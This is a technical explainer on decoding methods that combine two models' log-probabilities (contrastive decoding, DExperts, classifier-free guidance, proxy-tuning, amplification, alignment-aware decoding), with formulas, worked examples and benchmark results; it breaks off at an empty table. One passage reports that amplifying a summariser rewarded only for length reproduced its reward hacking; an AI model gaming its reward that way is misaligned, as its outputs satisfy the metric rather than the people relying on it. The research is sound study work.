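Contrastive decoding uses two models of different sizes, and neither needs any fine-tuning. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, call the large one the expert and the small one the amateur. Among the tokens that pass a plausibility filter, their method looks for those with the highest

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(v)-\log p_{\text{small}}(v).$$

Li and colleagues suggested future work contrasting an early and a late checkpoint of one model. Alignment-aware decoding later applied the same score to a tuned model and the model it was tuned from.

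Contrastive decoding subtracts a smaller model's log-probabilities from a larger model's, which isolates what only the larger model learned. Both models repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the smaller one does so more, so subtracting it penalises repetition and drift. Li and colleagues had people compare continuations of news, Wikipedia and story openings. For coherence, the raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the most probable tokens. For fluency, they preferred it 1.4 times as often.

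A good amateur has the same faults as the expert, but worse. Within the GPT-2 family, text quality was best with the largest model as expert and the smallest as amateur. An even weaker amateur, which predicted each word from the two before it, did badly because its mistakes were too crude to resemble the expert's. Text generated with it scored 0.73 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale up to 1. Text generated with the smallest GPT-2 model as amateur scored at least 0.92 in all three domains.

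With a tuned model as expert, an amateur brings in a second difference. If the amateur is a small pretrained model, the log-ratio is the effect of tuning the large model plus the effect of its size:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{large, tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{small}}(v)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{large, tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{large, ref}}(v)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{large, ref}}(v)}{p_{\text{small}}(v)}.$$

If the amateur has had the same tuning as the expert, the subtraction removes much of the tuning effect and leaves mainly the effect of size. When Li and colleagues used such a pair for summarisation, with a small model fine-tuned on summaries as the amateur, the output overlapped less with human-written summaries than ordinary beam search output did. They attribute this to both models' most likely summaries already being good, which leaves few shared faults to subtract. Later experiments directly compared an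 amateur with the true predecessor of a chat model.

### A model tuned towards the fault

A developer who can name the unwanted trait can train a model to show it and subtract that. DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, starts from a pretrained model, adds an expert tuned on desirable text and subtracts an anti-expert tuned on undesirable text:

$$\log p_{\text{pre}}(v)+\gamma\,\big[\log p_{\text{expert}}(v)-\log p_{\text{anti}}(v)\big].$$

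They applied it to GPT-2 Large. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. For each of 10,000 harmless openings, the system generated 25 continuations, and an automatic classifier checked whether any was toxic.

| Method (γ = 2) | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
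|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a larger GPT-2 model finds the text, and lower values indicate more fluent writing. The last row reuses GPT-2 itself as the expert, so the score becomes

$$\log p_{\text{pre}}(v)+\gamma\,\big[\log p_{\text{pre}}(v)-\log p_{\text{anti}}(v)\big].$$

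Subtracting the toxic anti-expert from GPT-2, without adding the non-toxic expert, has exactly the form of amplification, with the toxic model as reference. It still removes most of the toxicity but reduces fluency much more than the full method does. This is probably because the anti-expert has learned both to be toxic and to write like a comment section, so subtracting it steers away from both. The non-toxic expert also learned from comments, so in the full method the comment style cancels out and the difference in toxicity remains.

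An anti-expert also gives only a direction to avoid. When Liu, Sap and colleagues steered neutral openings towards positive sentiment, 94% of continuations were positive with both an expert and an anti-expert, against 61% with the anti-expert alone and 50% for plain GPT-2. A reference tuned towards a fault therefore works best when paired with a matching model trained without the fault. This can take little data. An anti-expert trained on about 650 toxic comments, with an expert trained on an equally small set, reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best competing method after about three minutes of training on one GPU.

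### The same model without its instruction

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. Researchers first used it to make image generators follow their prompts more closely, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to text. The software runs the same model twice, with and without the prompt *c*. If *s* is the text generated so far, the score is

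$$\log p(v\mid c,s)+\gamma\,\big[\log p(v\mid c,s)-\log p(v\mid s)\big].$$

Sanchez and colleagues write γ for what is 1 + γ here, so their common setting of 1.5 is a strength of 0.5. The term in brackets isolates the effect of the prompt. In one example, they told the chat model GPT4All to respond enthusiastically and asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling produced a dry account despite the instruction. At γ = 4, the reply began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and then covered the facts.

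At γ = 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). But all four LLaMA sizes lost accuracy on TriviaQA (general knowledge), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). On arithmetic problems with written reasoning, low strengths helped two fine-tuned chat models, while high strengths kept the answers in a valid format but made more of them wrong.

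Guidance makes a tuned model follow its prompt more closely. It does not amplify the tuning itself, because a habit that the model shows with or without the prompt appears in both terms and cancels. In one variant, the subtracted term uses a negative prompt describing the behaviour to avoid, rather than no prompt, so the subtraction isolates the difference between two instructions. Guidance suits users whose model neglects its instructions or who have no other checkpoint to subtract.

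### Adding a small pair's log-ratio to a larger model

Nothing in the closed-form optimum requires the reference probabilities and the reward to come from models of the same size. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, take the reward from a small tuned model and its predecessor, and the starting probabilities from a large pretrained model:

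$$\log p_{\text{large, pre}}(v)+\alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{small, tuned}}(v)-\log p_{\text{small, pre}}(v)\big].$$

Emulated fine-tuning sets α = 1. The paper that introduced it gives the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but it is the wrong city. The large pretrained model scores the right city above other cities but may answer with a year. The log-ratio of the small tuned model to its pretrained version is higher for places than for years, so adding it to the large model's scores gives the right city. The method has the same per-token normalisation error as amplification.

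Liu, Han and colleagues use the same formula under the name proxy-tuning. They point out that the terms can also be grouped as the small tuned model plus the contrastive decoding score, which is the difference between a large and a small pretrained model.

With α = 1, these methods are meant to give the large model tuning it never had, whereas amplification goes beyond the tuning a model already has. A gain over the untuned large model is therefore no evidence of a gain over a tuned one. On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning with a 7B pair raised the pretrained Llama 2 70B from 9.6% to 32.0%, but Meta's own 70B chat model scored 51.8%.

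Three later studies apply the formula to reasoning and other post-training. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics as the small pair. They assume that this training changes few tokens, and in similar ways at every model size. To support this, they gave the pretrained 32B model solutions written by its RL-trained version, one token at a time. The pretrained model's top prediction matched the next token 95% of the time.

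ThinkLogit, the method in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), aims to make a 32B model that normally gives short solutions write long ones with backtracking and self-checks. It uses a 1.5B model that learned this style from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. *Logit Grafting* transfers the effect of post-training from a 1.5B model to a 7B one, and reports that this changes only 4–13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the model is uncertain.

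### How much of the gap to a tuned large model they close

All of these studies include a tuned large model in at least one experiment. The usual measure is the gap closed, which is the improvement over the untuned large model divided by the improvement from actually tuning that model. The table gives each study's average over its main benchmarks, or the range where the study reports one.

| Method | Untuned large model | Small pair | Tuned large model | Gap closed |
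|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning | Llama 2 13B | 7B | Llama 2 13B Chat | 91% |
| Proxy-tuning | Llama 2 70B | 7B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 88% |
| RAST | Qwen2.5 14B | 7B | The 14B model after RL | 84% |
| RAST | Qwen2.5 32B | 7B | The 32B model after RL | 63% |
| RAST | Qwen2.5 32B | 14B | The 32B model after RL | 85% |
| ThinkLogit | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.5B | s1.1-32B, tuned on 1,000 examples | 45% |
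| ThinkLogit | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, tuned on 800,000 examples | 30% |
| Logit grafting | A 7B model | 1.5B | The post-trained 7B model | 84–92% |

Proxy-tuning's results vary widely around the average, depending on the task. With a 70B model, it eliminated toxic output, as direct tuning did, and closed 97% of the gap in following open-ended instructions, but only 53% of the gap in arithmetic. When the small model was a 7B specialist in Python code, proxy-tuning closed about 30% of the gap on two programming benchmarks, and on one of them the 70B combination scored lower than the 7B specialist (50.6 against 53.6). The small pair seems to transfer manner and format almost completely, but much less of its skill.

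The share of the gap closed also makes the method look better than it is, because the small tuned model may already be far better than the large untuned one. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, RAST used the 14B pair to raise the 32B model's score from 68.6% to 80.7%, which is 95% of the way to the RL-trained 32B model's 81.3%. But the RL-trained 14B model scores 78.2% by itself, which is already 76% of the way. Across the six benchmarks, the combination beats the 14B model alone by 0.6 to 6.5 points. *Logit Grafting* reports that the 7B combination outperforms the small tuned model "in several settings", which suggests that in others it does not.

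Mitchell and colleagues avoid this problem by placing the small tuned model at 0% and the large tuned model at 100%. On that scale, emulated fine-tuning scored nearly 70% for factual accuracy, averaged over the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, and less for helpfulness. Proxy-tuning's arithmetic result at 70B would be 31% on this scale, compared with 53% on the usual measure. The 70% figure relies on GPT-4 as judge. In a check on 100 responses, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error, although GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements the researchers examined.

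In a few cases, the borrowed log-ratio worked better than tuning the large model directly. Proxy-tuned Llama 2 70B answered 92.3% of the misleading questions truthfully, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, though its answers were slightly less informative. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights alone preserves more of its knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues report that the 32B model with the 14B pair usually has lower average accuracy than the RL-trained 32B model, but matches or exceeds it in pass@k on all six benchmarks. These results are evidence against the tuned large models, but they come from replacing the tuning, so they provide little evidence about amplifying it.

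Some of the experiments have no tuned large model for comparison, so they don't show how much training the large model directly would have helped. In two of these, RAST raised Llama 3.1 70B from 56.1% to 82.2% on grade-school arithmetic and a 14B Qwen model from 62.1% to 66.5% on programming. The small model used with Llama had also trained on problems from the same arithmetic collection.

One experiment does start from a tuned large model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Zhang and colleagues added to it the log-ratio of a 1.5B model before and after reinforcement learning. The score rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 35.0% to 37.9% on the 2025 one. Each year's AIME has 30 problems and the model attempted each one eight times, so it got about four more attempts right out of 240 in 2024 and seven more in 2025. These gains are too small to settle whether the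 method works on tuned models. The 32B model also hadn't been through the reinforcement learning that produced the log-ratio, so the experiment tested adding new tuning rather than amplifying the tuning the model already had.

Training the small model specifically for its role made little difference. Zhang and colleagues trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of solutions. Each pair had one solution from the small model and one from the 32B model, and only one of the two was correct. The average score rose from 42.5% to 43.5%, but programming performance got worse because all the pairs were about mathematics.

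### Tokenizers, prompts and missing checkpoints

Like amplification, these methods need a shared tokenizer, but the models can come from different families. Where tokenizers differ, Zhang and colleagues map each token to the one with the most similar spelling in the other vocabulary. With this mapping, their Qwen pair improved three instruction-tuned models from other families on MATH500, by up to 25.9 points. *Logit Grafting* uses a similar mapping and reports a 15% rise for LLaMA-3-8B on arithmetic.

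Closed models add a further limit if their interface returns only the most probable tokens. Liu, Sap and colleagues could still detoxify a version of GPT-3 using its 100 most probable tokens. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues had only the top five and could not make the model continue a partial answer, so they tested only multiple-choice questions about recent news. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

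The prompt has to match as well. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed layout of markers around each message, which may not have appeared in a pretrained model's training data. Giving both models the template can therefore distort the log-ratio, but giving each model its usual layout adds the effect of the layout to the ratio, just as classifier-free guidance picks up the effect of a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used a 1.5B pair whose training prompt differed from the one used for the combination. This pair closed 40% of the gap for the 32B model on MATH500, compared with 82% for the 7B pair. They attribute the weaker result to the prompt, but the pair was also much smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of model size.

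Compatible vocabularies do not guarantee useful guidance. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested combinations of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks. When the large model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, a smaller aligned model chose the token instead. The results ranged from clear gains to severe losses, and Qwen models did badly as guides for larger Qwen models on every benchmark. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work, but pairs in which the small model chose more than about a fifth of the tokens tended to do worse. Because this method uses the small model's token directly, without subtracting its predecessor, it passes on the small model's gaps in knowledge more directly than a log-ratio does. Even so, trying a pair on a small sample of the intended task is safer than choosing it by family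 or vocabulary alone.

If the developer never released the true predecessor, the pretrained model and a small amateur are both imperfect substitutes. Someone with enough computing power could recreate the missing checkpoint by running SFT on the pretrained model with public data, but the log-ratio would include the differences between the public data and the developer's. A smaller model from the same family may have a complete set of checkpoints, and the log-ratio between two of them could be added to the large tuned model's scores. The AIME experiment comes closest to this, but it doesn't show whether a small pair can strengthen a stage that the large model has already completed.

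## Setting the strength and limiting which tokens change

With the two models chosen, the main setting left is the strength γ. Suppose four tokens can come next at some point in a text:

| Token | Reference | Tuned | Log-ratio | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.099 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
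| D | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0 |

Tuning moved probability from A to B, but A is still the most likely token under the tuned model. Amplification is meant to strengthen this shift, and B becomes the most likely token once γ passes about 0.47, reaching a probability of 0.50 at γ = 1. But tuning also made D ten times as likely, while making B only a third more likely. Each unit of γ applies those factors again, so D overtakes B just before γ = 3. At γ = 5, D has 98% of the probability, compared with 0.1% under the tuned model.

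D's log-ratio is also the least reliable of the four. Doubling the reference model's probability for D from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would reduce D's share at γ = 3 from 0.43 to 0.09. Training data rarely determine such small probabilities to within a factor of two, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens like D.

Li and colleagues report a case from contrastive decoding in which the token "NetMessage" had the highest log-ratio, although a sensible continuation was "1961". The larger model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the smaller model gave it a far lower one.

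### The plausibility filter

A plausibility filter removes such tokens before amplification. It admits a token *v* only if

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\;\ge\;\varphi\,\max_u p_{\text{tuned}}(u).$$

Li and colleagues introduced the rule with φ = 0.1, and Berdoz and colleagues apply the same kind of filter to the tuned model in alignment-aware decoding. In the example, the cut-off is 0.05 (a tenth of 0.50), so the filter removes D, and B again has the highest probability at γ = 3, at 0.71.

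The filter becomes stricter as the tuned model becomes more confident. With φ = 0.1, if one token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token can pass. This protects easy steps, where the right token has a log-ratio near zero. After the word piece "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the filter leaves it as the only choice.

It also makes very large strengths usable. Dividing every score by γ does not change the ranking and gives

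$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)+\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}.$$

With φ = 0.1, the tuned log-probabilities of any two admitted tokens differ by at most log 10, or 2.3. The first term therefore stops mattering as γ grows, and the token with the highest log-ratio takes nearly all the probability. At γ = 10, B has 98% of the filtered probability. Contrastive decoding and alignment-aware decoding choose the token with the highest log-ratio inside the filter, which is equivalent to amplifying at unlimited strength with only the filter restricting the choice.

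When Li and colleagues removed the filter, MAUVE, a measure of resemblance to human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. The strength was unlimited, which made this the most severe test of removing the filter. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added the same filter to classifier-free guidance, which they used to make chat models obey developers' standing instructions. They varied both the strength and the threshold, and found that the filter brought only modest gains.

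The filter also limits what amplification can achieve. If the tuned model's most likely token has a probability of 0.50, a token at 0.04 cannot appear, however much tuning raised its probability.

### Gates

A gate determines whether to amplify at a given position. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the software draws a token from the tuned model and computes its log-ratio. If the log-ratio is below a threshold τ, tuning made the token less likely, so the software discards it and draws again from the amplified distribution. Otherwise it keeps the first token.

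In the example, with τ = −0.1, only A triggers a second draw. With γ = 1 and no filter, B has a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.50 when amplification applies at every position. Much of the increase comes from drawing again, since B would reach 0.60 even if the software redrew from the tuned model (γ = 0). Tests of this gate should therefore include a run with γ = 0. The filter is still necessary, because without it the second draw would return D 43% of the time at γ = 3.

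For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO and amplified at γ = 0.1, a threshold of −0.5 changed 1.8% of positions, −0.2 changed 5.2%, and 0 changed 20%. Accuracy was highest at −0.2.

The alternative is to amplify only where the tuned model is uncertain. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v),$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The tuned distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.95, so a gate at 0.5 would amplify there and a gate at 1.0 would not.

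*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an entropy gate under the name minimal test-time intervention. The method takes its contrast from classifier-free guidance, not from a reference model. It subtracts the prediction the same model makes when "OUTPUT ERROR" is added to its input, at a strength of γ = 0.5. The results are therefore evidence about where to intervene, but little evidence of how well a tuned model's log-ratio works. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, with greedy decoding and a gate at 0.5.

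| Model | No guidance | Guidance everywhere | Guidance with gate | Share of tokens guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.7 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 79.4 | 82.8 | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 31.2% |

Gated guidance beat guidance applied at every token on all five models. The large gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B should be discounted, because about a third of it comes from one science benchmark where greedy decoding made the model repeat itself and score 29%. Sampling might have prevented the repetition without any guidance.

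Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A gate threshold of 0.5 helped four of the models but lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B from 54.2% to 51.7%, while a threshold of 1.0 raised it to 62.9%. With 240 attempts per setting, some of that difference is probably noise, and picking the best threshold on the test problems overstates the gain.

They also tested guidance separately at high-entropy and low-entropy positions. Guiding Qwen3-8B only where entropy exceeded 1.5, about 2% of tokens, raised its AIME score from 73.8% to 78.3%. Guiding it only at the other positions lowered the score to 71.7%, a loss of five correct answers out of 240. These results are stronger evidence that low-entropy positions don't need guidance than that guiding them does harm.

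Yang and colleagues also tried a form of contrastive decoding on Ling-mini-2.0, subtracting 1.5 times a weaker model's log-probability from the stronger model's. Without a gate, the AIME score fell from 60% to 3.3%. A gate at 2.0, which affected about one token in a thousand, raised it to 66.7%, but a gate at 0.5 gave only 1.7%. The score fell so far because the formula weights the two models by 1 and −1.5. Where they agree, each token's score is minus half its log-probability, so the least likely tokens score highest. Amplification uses weights of 1 + γ and −γ, which sum to one, so agreement between the models leaves the prediction unchanged at any strength.

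There is some evidence that the log-ratio is the better of the two gates. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* replaced selected tokens of a reference model with the tuned model's choices, and matched the tuned model's accuracy with the fewest replacements when it used the log-ratio to pick the positions. KL divergence needed more replacements, and entropy needed the most.

### Temperature and top-p

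Most chat software already adjusts the next-token distribution with temperature and top-p sampling. Temperature divides all logits by a number *T* before the softmax, so values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

Dividing both models' logits by the temperature *T* before amplification gives the same result as dividing the amplified logits by *T* afterwards. Dividing only one model's logits gives a different result, because it changes the log-ratio between the models.

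The filter's effect depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. If it is applied after, a threshold of φ acts like a threshold of φ^*T* on the original probabilities. At *T* = 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 acts like 0.32, and the example loses C as well as D. At *T* = 2, it acts like 0.01. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by filtering before applying temperature.

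Top-p sampling after amplification cannot replace the filter. At γ = 3 without a filter, top-p with *p* = 0.95 keeps D, B and A but drops C, even though the tuned model assigns C about a hundred times the probability of D. The same setting keeps A, B and C when applied to the tuned model *before* amplification, but it is looser than the filter when the model strongly favours one token. If the leading token has a probability of 0.94, top-p still admits the runner-up, however unlikely it is.

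With a log-ratio gate, temperature and top-p affect the first draw and so the number of second draws. At *T* = 0.5 the tuned model would draw A 60% of the time instead of 50%, so the gate would open more often. A threshold chosen at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another. Entropy also changes if the software computes it after applying the temperature. In the example it falls from 0.95 to 0.76, which would close a gate set at 0.9. The simplest way to keep these settings independent is to compute the filter and the entropy from the tuned model at *T* = 1, then amplify, then apply temperature and top-p.

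### How far strength can go

Liu and colleagues tested decoding-time realignment at strengths well above that of the tuned model. For two tasks, they also retrained models with the correspondingly weaker penalties to compare them with the decoding-time approximation. The original tuned models all had a training penalty of β = 0.1.

The first task used the summariser rewarded only for writing 40 to 50 tokens. As λ (which is 1 + γ) rose, the amplified and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. A judge model found that summary quality fell in both, so amplification also reproduced the reward hacking.

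For the second task, a larger T5 model learned from human preferences to summarise Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 test posts. The judge rated amplified and retrained models similarly, and some weaker penalties beat the original one when the model was tuned by reinforcement learning. After DPO with the same β, the better values of λ were below 1, so the tuning had already gone too far and the best γ was negative.

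The third task was to turn a list of arguments for and against something into prose without adding any. At λ = 0.011, close to the reference model, the model invented arguments in a text about student loans. At λ = 2 it used only the listed arguments. At λ = 5 it copied them word for word, with stray fragments such as "text20" between them. The evaluation set had only 11 prompts, so these results are mainly illustrative.

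Zephyr-7B produced its answer about the fake credit card, with run-together words such as "circumstanceshould" and "Intentionaluse", at λ = 10. The published algorithm has no plausibility filter, so tokens like D are a likely cause of these errors. Liu and colleagues also stored both models' weights in 4 bits to save memory, and λ = 10 multiplies any rounding error in the log-ratio by nine.

More moderate strengths did not help Zephyr either. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to score answers to two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10, the model did about as well at λ = 1 as at any value from 0 to 2. A version retrained for λ = 0.5 scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, but kept more of its skill at mathematics. So the best strength depends on the task as well as the model.

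### Choosing γ on held-out prompts

These results suggest a procedure that needs no training:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that resemble the intended use, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. A win rate measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, and on 1,000 prompts about 1.6.
2. Fix the temperature and top-p, and start with the filter at φ = 0.1.
3. Try γ = −0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The negative value will reveal a model that already has too much tuning. The small ones matter for reasoning models, where 0.1 has been enough.
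4. Score the outputs with a judge, reward model or answer checker that played no part in the tuning, and read some of them.
5. Among the strengths that score about equally well, take the smallest, try a gate if confident steps seem to suffer, and run the final test once.

The log-ratio can't serve as the score in step 4. At any position, its average under the amplified distribution rises with γ by construction, so a larger γ would always score higher.

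The judge may miss some kinds of damage, so a few automatic checks should run alongside it. One is a check for repetition, which lowers the share of distinct four-word sequences. Yang and colleagues saw a related fault when they guided Qwen3-8B at every token. In one mathematics problem, the model kept making a claim and taking it back. Another check is for growing length, because judges are biased towards long answers.

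Repetition counts don't detect broken words, so these need a separate check, such as the share of words missing from a dictionary. When Li and colleagues removed their filter, the output was gibberish but got a perfect diversity score because it had no repetition.

A rise in the KL divergence of the amplified distribution from the tuned one, averaged over positions, is often the earliest sign of trouble. In the four-token example, the divergence is 0.04 at γ = 1 and 2.39 at γ = 3, where D has most of the probability. With the filter, it is only 0.20 at γ = 3. A sudden jump between neighbouring strengths therefore suggests that amplification is making near-impossible tokens likely.

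Once a developer has found a good strength, they can either keep amplifying at inference or retrain the model. Liu and colleagues recommend using the sweep to find promising penalties and retraining only at those values.

### Ruling out a change of temperature

A gain over the tuned model may have nothing to do with what the tuning taught. Suppose tuning only sharpened the reference model, making every likely token likelier and every unlikely one rarer, so that the tuned probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to a power *k* above 1. The log-probability under the reference model is then 1/*k* times the tuned one, plus a constant, and the amplified score becomes

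$$(1+\gamma)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)-\frac{\gamma}{k}\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)=\frac{k+\gamma(k-1)}{k}\,\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v),$$

again up to a constant. Multiplying log-probabilities by a number is the same as dividing the temperature by it. Amplification would therefore match the tuned model run alone at temperature

$$T=\frac{k}{k+\gamma(k-1)}.$$

With *k* = 2, a strength of 1 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.67, and a strength of 4 to a temperature of 0.33. As γ grows, the temperature approaches zero and sampling approaches greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature would have the same effect without the second model.

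Real tuning is rarely pure sharpening. In the four-token example no single *k* fits, because tuning brought A and B closer together and moved B and C apart. Amplification puts B ahead of A, which no temperature can do. But if part of the change is sharpening, part of the gain from amplification may come from that sharpening, since a lower temperature often helps on tasks with one right answer. The comparison should therefore include a temperature sweep of the tuned model, with greedy decoding, on the same held-out prompts. If the gain appears when both systems decode greedily, it cannot come from sharpening, because temperature does not change which token is most likely.

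The filter should be tested separately, because it removes unlikely tokens even at γ = 0. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, studied models that answer questions about images. Several methods try to stop such models from mentioning absent objects by subtracting the model's predictions for a damaged version of the image. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, one model gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. A filter at 0.1 removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No", even without the subtraction.

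On six other measures, sampling with the filter alone beat both subtraction methods that Yin and colleagues tested. Under greedy decoding, where the filter alone has no effect, subtraction made all six worse. The filter accounted for less of the gain on the yes-or-no benchmark POPE, where it added 1.2 to 1.6 points alone and 1.3 to 2.8 when combined with subtracting predictions for a noisy image.

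Bendre and colleagues repeated the comparison on image descriptions. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the picture. Both subtraction methods use γ = 1 and a filter at 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Subtracting predictions for a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
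| Subtracting predictions from the least informative image parts | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Subtraction seems to help Qwen2.5-VL when compared with plain sampling, but it gives worse results than the filter alone or greedy decoding. These methods contrast two inputs to one model, so the result does not apply to contrasting a tuned model with its predecessor, where the log-ratio contains the effect of training. However, a study of that contrast could still credit amplification with the filter's effect if it compares filtered amplification with unfiltered sampling.

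Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtracted difference with random noise of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, the noise did better than the noisy-image method, 51.4 against 57.2, and about as well as the other method. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that guiding text away from the meaningless word "apple" improved on no guidance, though less than guiding it away from "OUTPUT ERROR" did. For amplification, a comparable control would shuffle the log-ratios among the tokens that pass the filter. If the shuffled version scores as well as the original, the gain does not depend on what the model learned in fine-tuning.

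## Measured gains over preference-tuned chat models

Much of the evidence on chat models comes from Berdoz and colleagues, who presented alignment-aware decoding at ICML 2026. They compared it with ordinary decoding on four models and six preference datasets. It raised the average reward score in all 24 combinations, adding 1.7 to 25 times as much to the tuned model's score as DPO had added to the reference model's. Other results in the paper suggest that these ratios are high partly because amplification is powerful and partly because the tuning was weak.

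### How alignment-aware decoding picks a token

The decoder needs a tuned model, its SFT predecessor, a filter threshold and a length limit. For each token, it

1. runs both models on the prompt and the text so far;
2. computes the log-ratio of every token in the vocabulary;
3. applies the plausibility filter, with a threshold of 0.1 in the main experiments;
4. takes the remaining token with the highest log-ratio;
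5. returns the text if that token ends the response or the text has reached the limit, and otherwise appends the token and starts again.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether children can watch *The Dark Knight*. With greedy decoding, the tuned model answers yes and adds a recommendation. Alignment-aware decoding opens with "Children" instead of "Yes" and warns against the film for those under 13. A few words later, the tuned model's first choice is "able", but the decoder picks "suitable", so the answer says that young children "may not be suitable to watch" the film. "Suitable" passes the filter because it fits the preceding words, and the decoder then picks it because it has the highest log-ratio, even though the sentence has no good way to continue.

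### Models, scores and opponents

Berdoz and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion. They tuned each model for two epochs at β = 0.1, on a tenth of the training split of each of six datasets: UltraFeedback, Argilla, the OpenRLHF mixture, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness), Skywork and Nectar. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

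Berdoz and colleagues scored the responses with a separate reward model, which they call the oracle. For the first four datasets, they trained it on the full training split. For Skywork and Nectar, they used existing reward models and took test prompts from AlpacaEval.

Alignment-aware decoding was compared with four other methods, including greedy decoding with the reference model, greedy decoding with the tuned model, and best-of-2. Best-of-2 samples two responses from the tuned model and keeps the one that a weaker reward model prefers. That reward model was trained on the same tenth of the data as the tuned model.

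The last opponent also uses the log-ratio, but at a fixed strength. The paper calls it a variation of emulated fine-tuning that starts from the reference model with β = 4, and gives no formula. If β multiplies the log-ratio, the score is

$$\log p_{\text{ref}}(v)+4\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(v)\big],$$

which is amplification with λ = 4, or γ = 3. If β divided the log-ratio, the result would be a blend containing a quarter of the tuning, and it should score somewhere between the two models. It outscores the greedy tuned model in all 24 combinations, so β almost certainly multiplies. This "baseline" is therefore ordinary amplification, and its successes count in favour of the technique as much as those of alignment-aware decoding do.

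### Gains in reward score

The table shows one model for each dataset. Scores are comparable only within a row. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle scored alignment-aware decoding (AAD) higher than the opponent.

| Dataset and model | Reference | Tuned | Best-of-2 | γ = 3 | AAD | AAD beats tuned | AAD beats γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
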